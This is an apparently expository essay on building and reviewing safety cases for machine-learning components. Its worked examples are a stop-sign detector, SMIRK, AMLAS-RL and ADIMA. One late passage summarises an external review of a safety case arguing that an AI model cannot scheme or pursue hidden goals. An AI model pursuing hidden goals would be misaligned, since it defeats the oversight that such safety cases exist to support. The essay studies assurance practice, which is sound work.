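At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), with half a second to react and gentle braking at 2 m/s², the car needs about 52 metres to stop. It therefore has 2.1 seconds, or 63 frames, to recognise the sign as it travels from 80 to 52 metres away.

The tests produced four late signs in 60 approaches because the missed frames were concentrated in a few approaches. The detector missed 85% of frames in four approaches and about 2.5% in the other 56. If the misses had been scattered at random, a group of five frames would contain three or more misses about 0.5% of the time, and the chance of this happening in all twelve groups before the 52-metre point would be practically zero. The safety engineer would then expect no late signs. The team therefore has to run the decision rule on the recorded sequences and count late signs directly.

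Developers can write a requirement for sequences from the start. SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system of Borg and colleagues, must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image in 99% of groups of five consecutive images (half a second of video). This is stricter than another SMIRK requirement, which allows a miss rate of 7% within 50 metres. If misses were independent, a 7% rate would lead to two or more misses in about 4% of groups, and meeting the 99% requirement would take a rate of about 3.3%.

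How late the car recognises the sign also matters. These figures are for the specimen car at 30 miles an hour.

| Distance at which the car recognises the sign | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 52 m or more | Gentle stop |
| 25 m | Hard braking at 4.9 m/s², with a risk of a rear-end collision |
| 15 m | Even at 6 m/s², the car crosses the stop line at about 20 mph |

A gentle stop from 40 miles an hour takes 89 metres, but SR1 does not require the detector to recognise the sign from more than 80 metres away. A detector that met SR1 could therefore still recognise the sign too late to stop gently.

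Finally, the team needs to know how often this happens. Suppose the car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, 0.2% of them in high fog after dark, and the permitted rate is one late sign in 100,000 miles. If 4 of 60 signs are late under this pair of conditions, the pair alone produces one late sign in 37,500 miles. The true rate could be as high as 15%, which would mean one late sign in about 17,000 miles.

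The other 1,140 approaches had no late signs, but they cannot show that the car is within its limit either. Even if they matched the mix of conditions on the road, they would support only a rate below 0.26%, or one late sign in 1,900 miles. It would take about 60,000 approaches without a late sign to show the permitted rate by testing the detector alone. The safety engineer will probably have to rely on other parts of the car as well.

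### Choosing a response to the failure

If the team retrains the model in response to the failed pair, they have to repeat the tests for every pair, including those the old model passed.

Narrowing the ODD avoids retraining, but the car then has to notice high fog after dark and stop safely or hand over control. Suppose a monitor recognises those conditions in 90% of approaches. If its misses were unrelated to the detector's, it would reduce late signs in this pair to one in 375,000 miles. In the worst case it would make no difference, because the 10% of approaches it misses could include every one in which the detector fails. This is a realistic worry if both depend on the same wet camera, so a separate visibility sensor would be better.

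A second source of information about the signs themselves could help in all conditions. A digital map, for example, works equally well in fog, but it lacks new signs and temporary ones at roadworks. Hawkins and colleagues allow weaker requirements for the model when components without machine learning provide redundancy. The team would still have to show that the map and the detector rarely fail on the same sign.

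The safety engineer should reject the detector for this use if none of these measures brings the risk within the limit, or if nobody can explain the four late signs well enough to choose between the measures.

The 2021 version of AMLAS requires an erroneous behaviour log, in which the team records the errors it expects from the model so that engineers can plan a response. In one example, a pedestrian briefly disappears behind another object. The pedestrian is still there, so the car can ignore a missing detection that lasts only a few frames. The stop-sign log should record that misses in fog can last for most of an approach, which is too long to handle by ignoring a few frames.

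### When the report goes out of date

The first page of the report should identify the exact model file, camera, computer, software versions and ODD to which the results apply. A change to any of them puts some of the evidence in doubt.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | All tests and proofs | The whole of stage 5 |
| Quantised weights or a new software library | All scores, especially those near a limit, and all proofs | Verification on the car's own computer |
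| New camera, lens or mounting | All tests with images from the old camera | Paired recordings with both cameras, then the tests if the results differ |
| New region, sign design or traffic | The list of conditions and how often each occurs | The gap analysis, with tests of new conditions |
| Higher speed or weaker brakes | The stopping distances | The calculation, and the count of late signs |

Quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, can have a small effect on average but still change the result for one pair. In the specimen, severe damage in the dark passed with a lower limit of 95.2%. A loss of 0.3 percentage points across all conditions would leave the overall score at 96.8%, which still looks safe, but would change that pair from passed to undecided.

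Hawkins and colleagues require the team to repeat the deployment process for every update of the component. Changes outside the component are easier to miss. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer that classified cases correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, and its discovery in deployment led the team to re-evaluate the original hazard analysis, although the model had not changed.

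### Recording doubts about the evidence

A safety case can also weaken when someone thinks of a new defeater, the term safety engineers use for any condition or gap that would weaken or invalidate a claim. For the claim that fog caused the misses, one defeater is "unless oncoming headlights caused them." *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from published safety arguments into seven broad categories, which a team could use as prompts to find defeaters in its own safety case.

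*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt. Its 16 criteria for good records come from a review of 46 papers. The card lists the claim in doubt, the reason for the doubt, who raised it, the conditions that would trigger it, and the part of the system it affects. It also has fields for the response, the limits of that response, the remaining risk and a status such as open or mitigated. The trigger and the remaining risk would be the most valuable additions to the specimen's gap list, because a later reader could use them to decide when to reopen a closed entry.

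A complete card can still contain poor reasoning. In one example, a drone combines radar, camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft, and disagreement between the sensors delays its response. The card lists delays over 1.5 seconds as violations of a two-second limit, which does not follow without a further figure. The doubt also covers radar clutter and hidden objects, but the proposed remedy only keeps the camera from pointing near the sun. Such problems are easier to spot because the card puts the doubt and the remedy on the same page. Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones.

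Some researchers want to express the remaining doubt as a number. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reviews several such methods. One counts resolved defeaters, so an argument with nine of ten resolved scores "9 out of 10". The score is the same whether the unresolved defeater is a spelling mistake or the failure in fog. Other methods assign a degree of belief to each piece of evidence and calculate a value for the top claim. A recent one needs four numbers for each piece of evidence and three for each claim above it, and an argument can have 500 elements. When Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples of such methods, they had little success or got implausible results.

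These numbers differ from the confidence limits in the specimen, where anyone can repeat the method that gives a lower limit of 96.7% from 1,200 approaches. A claim of 86% confidence in the whole safety case rests mostly on somebody's judgement, but a reader can't tell that from the percentage. The report should therefore give confidence limits for the measurements and state the remaining doubts in words.

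### Whether reviewers find the flaws

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems. All relied on review, 12 used defeaters and nine used checklists. Thirteen viewed numerical confidence scores negatively, and only two had used one on a real system.

One participant's team had written safety cases for each release of its product. When it first tried raising doubts systematically, it found about 25 problems it had not noticed before, around 12 of which had no easy fix. The result is striking because the team knew the product well, but it is one person's recollection, with no comparison group. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the counts may not reflect the industry. Some interviewees also pointed out that the search for doubts has no natural end.

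Outside reviewers may have to find the argument in the documents before they can assess it, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which studies language models as reviewers of GSN safety cases. They can then spend whole rounds of review on presentation instead of reasoning. They also usually know less about the system than its developers assume. A short report with defined conditions and visible gaps makes the argument easier to find, but it can't supply the knowledge of the system that reviewers lack.

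A careful external review can find serious flaws in a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of an argument that an AI model cannot pursue hidden goals. The reviewers found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing reasoning steps and unresolved defeaters. Two of them examined every element of the argument. Each took a different branch, then criticised the other's work. Only five of the 19 practitioners in the interviews described checking each step of the reasoning in this way.

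Neither the interviews nor the external review measured how many flaws the readers missed. A team can estimate this for its own report if two people review it separately. If one finds $n_1$ flaws, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one reviewer finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with six in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. Borg and colleagues used such techniques, called capture-recapture, when they inspected the requirements for SMIRK. The simple formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so the estimate is too low if there is a subtle flaw that both reviewers are likely to miss. The team could also plant a few known errors in a copy of the report, such as a failed pair marked "excluded", and see whether the reviewers notice them.

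### Tools for writing and updating the report

A program can produce much of the report directly from the test results, including the counts, the limits and the marks in the grid. This prevents copying errors and makes it easy to rebuild the tables for a new model. The reasons for exclusions and the responses to failures still need a person's judgement.

Language models can help look for doubts about a safety case. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial cases, a car's adaptive cruise control and the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Human reviewers scored the parts of each defeater as absent, generic, or specific and reasonable, and the study also automates this review. The scores could help a team discard vague objections, but a high score would not show that the model had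 found the important ones.

Teams should also be cautious about letting software approve the argument. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) introduced errors into the logic of scientific papers and found that the review generators of the time failed to detect them. This result may not carry over to safety cases, which have a more explicit structure, and newer models may do better, so a team should test its tool on planted errors before relying on it.

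Other tools update the safety case after deployment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, calls this continuous recertification, in which the argument and its evidence change along with the system. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose a monitor for their self-parking car that combines live measurements of fog, light and other conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data. The monitor calculates how likely the object detector is to work correctly at that moment, and how uncertain that estimate is.

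*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a form of logic that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In a standard version, $r$ successes and $s$ failures give

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

For the 60 approaches in high fog after dark, with four late signs, belief is 0.90, disbelief 0.06 and uncertainty 0.03. The team has no tests for severe damage in bright light, so uncertainty there is 1. Like the grid, the method separates a lack of evidence from evidence of failure.

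Updating these values on the road requires a record of the signs the car missed. The car cannot count a sign that none of its sensors detected, so an automatic update could raise confidence in the detector while the misses continue. The manufacturer needs an independent check, such as comparing recorded drives with a surveyed map of stop signs.

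## What published safety cases have reported

Borg and colleagues published the complete safety case for SMIRK, their simulated pedestrian braking system, with its software and 185 gigabytes of annotated images. Outsiders can therefore check whether the numbers support the claims. When SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead, a trained detector uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

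Borg and colleagues kept the ODD small so that they could finish the safety case. The ODD covers a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### SMIRK's requirements and results

The table below gives the results on the verification data. The 93% target comes from an example in AMLAS, and most of the other targets come from earlier studies of pedestrian detection. Borg and colleagues checked the 93% target in simulation but did not derive it from a tolerable accident rate, which is how Paterson and colleagues suggest setting the target for the stop-sign detector.

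| Requirement | Limit as written | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Groups of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK met the other two numerical requirements. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, against a limit of 100.

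Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK's machine-learning component meets every requirement, but as the requirements are worded, it fails both with and without its anomaly detector. Without the anomaly detector, it makes about twice the permitted number of false detections. Adding the anomaly detector brings false detections within the limit but also rejects real pedestrians, raising the number of misses within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. As a result, 2.3% of the five-image groups contain two or more misses. The written requirement permits this in 1% of groups, but the results table gives the limit as 3%. One of these limits is presumably an error, and SMIRK passes only if 3% is correct.

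### Results for each slice of the data

The 208,884 verification images show three simulated figures (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker) and some cubes and pyramids. Each of the three figures follows 616 scripted routes. None of them appears in the development or internal test data, which makes this a harder test than a random split of the images would be. Infotiv ran the tests, and another company, Semcon, led the development of the detector.

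Each of the 1,848 walks produced about 110 images with a pedestrian, so counting the images greatly overstates the evidence. Any claim about people's appearance is based on three pedestrian figures.

Borg and colleagues report results for the whole set and for eight slices. The percentages below are shares of pedestrians found, calculated from the published counts because a few printed percentages do not match those counts.

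| Slice | Images with a pedestrian | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Running | 56,846 | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| At the edge of the image | 1,031 | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Male (the construction worker) | 67,609 | 99.9% | 96.2% |
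| Female | 67,569 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Child | 67,534 | 93.9% | 93.6% |

Most of the figures for the detector alone are higher than the 96.1% in the first table, partly because the total used to calculate the 96.1% also includes images without a pedestrian.

Most of the children SMIRK missed were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply. Within 80 metres, it detected the child in 99.4% of images.

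The result for pedestrians at the edge of the image is more serious. Borg and colleagues call them "occluded", although nothing stands in front of them. The camera's field of view is only 45 degrees, so a pedestrian near the road reaches the edge of the image only when close to the car. SMIRK missed 22% of these pedestrians. One of its robustness requirements is that the component performs as required in all situations within the ODD for pedestrians up to 50 metres away. The limit on misses at that distance is 7%. Borg and colleagues record the weakness in the erroneous behaviour log as an expected result but still count the requirement as met.

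### A failure that the slices do not show

The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses. All occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 involved the construction worker. Since the three pedestrian figures followed the same routes, each should appear in about 29,000 of the 87,000 pedestrian images within 50 metres. SMIRK's miss rate for the construction worker within that distance would therefore be about 9%, above the limit of 7%.

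This is not visible in the row for short distances or the row for the male figure, because both are above 96%. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome slice and show that SMIRK meets its requirements for them, but they do not give the same breakdown by distance for the construction worker. The label "male" is also misleading, because SMIRK missed the male figure only 109 times in about 67,600 on the internal test data, where he wore business casual clothes.

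SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so if the anomaly detector rejects an object in one image, the car ignores that object from then on. If the rejected images came from many different walks, the car would fail to brake in much more than 9% of walks.

### The braking tests

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole braking system. They varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction, which gives 2,430 combinations. From these they selected 25 tests that they say cover every pair of conditions.

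Twenty-five tests cannot cover every pair of appearance and direction, because six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs and each test can cover only one. The published list covers 21 pairs and omits, for example, any test in which the child walks straight towards the car.

The worst collision happened in the only test where the pedestrian ran straight towards the car. The pedestrian started 20 metres away and the car was travelling at 16 m/s, so a collision was hard to avoid. But braking at 6 m/s² from that distance would have halved the car's speed, and the car still hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. Borg and colleagues do not explain why it barely slowed. In another test, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s before the collision. Both tests count as passes because the criterion was only that SMIRK starts to brake.

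The other 23 tests ended without a collision. Repeats with random changes of up to 10% in the settings also passed, as did all the tests with cubes, cones and other simple shapes, for which SMIRK should not brake. The paper's first three authors then judged that the two main safety requirements had been met. They come from Semcon and the research institute RISE, which developed the detector, so this judgement was less independent than the image tests.

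Borg and colleagues acknowledge the simulator's limits. Nothing appears in a scene unless someone scripts it, so the detector never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a dog, a road sign or a bin. All pedestrians also have the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues therefore claim only that the evidence is sufficient for the ML component within this small ODD, and they say nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

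### AMLAS-RL: a vehicle that learns by trial and error

In a worked example for the reinforcement-learning version of AMLAS, Imrie and colleagues trained a simulated delivery vehicle to reach a goal before its energy ran out, while limiting its time in unsafe zones and avoiding an obstacle. They tested it in 500 missions with everything placed at random and in 250 that started close to the obstacle. They also used model checking, a formal method that calculates the probability of each outcome from a simplified description of the system.

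| | Limit | Random start | Start near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 20 steps | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions that hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle, a deliberately difficult condition. Testing on 500 random missions had not revealed this problem. Imrie and colleagues report the failure and advise going back to the stage where the training and test plans are made.

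The safety case treats the random missions as a pass, but the evidence for that is weak. The vehicle reached the goal in 304 of 500 missions (60.8%), which shows with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 57%. At the same observed rate, about 10,000 missions would be needed to show that the true rate is above 60%. The collision result is stronger, with an upper limit on the collision rate below 8%.

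The requirement limits the vehicle to 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the results give only an average over missions, so they do not show whether the vehicle stayed within that limit. The average would still be 15.5 if three-quarters of the missions avoided the zones completely and the rest spent 62 steps in them.

The probabilities used in the model checking come from 5,000 further simulated missions, so it cannot guarantee anything about the vehicle beyond what those missions showed. The formulas also contain a mistake. Imrie and colleagues use 2 as the code for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but swap the codes in the properties to be checked. As printed, the first property requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the software used the right codes, but AMLAS's written justification for formal properties is meant to catch this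 kind of error.

Imrie and colleagues leave work on a physical robot to the future. They also mention a 2024 safety case for a reinforcement-learning component on the QCar, a small physical vehicle. That project applied only three stages of AMLAS, after the component had been built.

### ADIMA: recognising lights on an aircraft

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied EASA's concept paper to ADIMA, a system that identifies the devices plugged into an aircraft's computers. ADIMA measures how the voltage across a device changes with the current and uses this curve to recognise LEDs of four colours. One version controls cabin lighting, where a failure matters little, and the other controls emergency lighting and has the highest assurance level, A.

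The data are real laboratory measurements, 20 from each of 20 LEDs per colour. Luettig and colleagues split these 1,600 curves at random into training and validation data, so measurements of the same LED could end up in both. The classifier's perfect score on them is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on new LEDs. Randomly splitting video frames causes the same problem when the results are used to predict performance on new roads.

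In further tests on artificially aged LEDs, the classifier recognised only 83.3% of the colours. It also assigned a colour to every motor and empty socket, usually with full confidence, so the system depends on a separate anomaly detector to reject them. That detector labelled 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged ones as new. The requirement sets limits of 5% and 1% for errors about an LED's health. Luettig and colleagues accept the higher rates because an aged LED still works and some new ones may have a short life. The argument is reasonable, but they should have included it in the requirement before the tests.

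The tests varied the temperature and cable length to cover the operating conditions, in most cases using only one LED of each colour. At high temperatures the classifier confused some yellow LEDs with other colours, which according to the paper needs further inspection. A green LED of a different type behaved like a blue one, and neither network detected this.

Luettig and colleagues list 13 EASA objectives that they did not cover. These include DM-08, on whether the data suit the ODD, LM-04, on performance in use, and LM-16, which includes the rule about pairs. These three do not apply to the cabin version but would matter for emergency lighting. The team says it lacks a reliable method for DM-08 because no one can say how much data is enough. They also tried a second approach, based on three broad properties that the FAA supports, and recorded the lack of coverage measures as a defeater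 in their argument.

They could not meet EASA's independence requirements either. Three people collected different parts of the data, but the person who collected the main test data also did the analysis and implementation.

### Wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment

Paterson and colleagues summarise two other applications of AMLAS. In one, Hawkins led a full safety case for a system that detects wildfires from satellite images. The argument focuses on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, and covers how the team controlled them across the stages of AMLAS.

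The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Festor and colleagues had considerable difficulty applying the first two stages of AMLAS to it, because intensive care is complex and the course of sepsis is uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe before they could write requirements for the model. Patient records don't provide a correct answer to test against, as labelled images do, because they show only what happened after the dose that was given. A high score for agreeing with past doctors would therefore not show that the recommendations are safe.

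### How practice compares with the guidance

Paterson and colleagues summarize the wildfire and sepsis cases without reporting how the teams covered the operating conditions or how many tests they ran. The other three cases can be compared directly.

| Case | Conditions covered | Confidence intervals | Test data | Who did the checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Single conditions for the detector; some pairs for the braking system | None | Simulated | A separate company in the same project |
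| AMLAS-RL | Random placements and one hard starting position | None | Simulated | A verification team, but all the authors share a department |
| ADIMA | Temperature and cable length, one at a time | None | Laboratory measurements | Three colleagues with overlapping tasks |

None of the three covers all pairs or all cells. The VerticalCAS study counted cells, but it is a study of coverage rather than a safety case. A count by pairs would have revealed SMIRK's failure involving the construction worker, using data the team already had.

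The missing intervals are harder to excuse, because they can be calculated without new tests. Luettig and colleagues point out that aviation already deals with this kind of uncertainty when certifying landing systems for poor visibility. Applicants can show compliance at a 90% confidence level by completing at least 46 successful approaches. By the formula for a run of passes, 46 successes without a failure support a success rate of about 95%.

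The three teams followed the process better than they handled the numbers. SMIRK has every document that AMLAS requires, with good traceability between them, and a reviewer who only checked that the documents exist would approve it. The problems appear when someone compares a limit in one table with the same limit in another, or adds up the misses for each figure.

### What the public cases reveal about confidential ones

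Confidential safety cases may cover operating conditions more thoroughly than SMIRK or ADIMA, which researchers built to try out a method. A manufacturer seeking approval should have much more evidence than those researchers did, including drives on real roads, and should have engineers who work on the safety case full time. The regulator can also ask for raw data and reject the application.

The mistakes, however, do not depend on the budget. They include a limit that changes between two documents, an average used in place of a maximum, and a failure that appears only when two conditions are combined. Borg and colleagues relied on the peer review of their paper to check the safety case, but the conflicting limits remain. A larger safety case has more places where such errors can occur.

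Companies also have reasons to publish less than researchers do. The industrial partners in SMIRK were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even though the system runs only in a simulator. The project had to remove most of the record of who contributed what, which Borg and colleagues admit weakens the validity of their work. Liability is a much greater risk for a company with cars on the road.

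Some operators of automated vehicles, including Waymo and Aurora, have published descriptions of how they structure their safety cases. These descriptions can show which claims a company thinks it has to prove. To judge whether it has proved them, a reader would also need the number of tests in each condition, the failures, and the limits the company set before testing.
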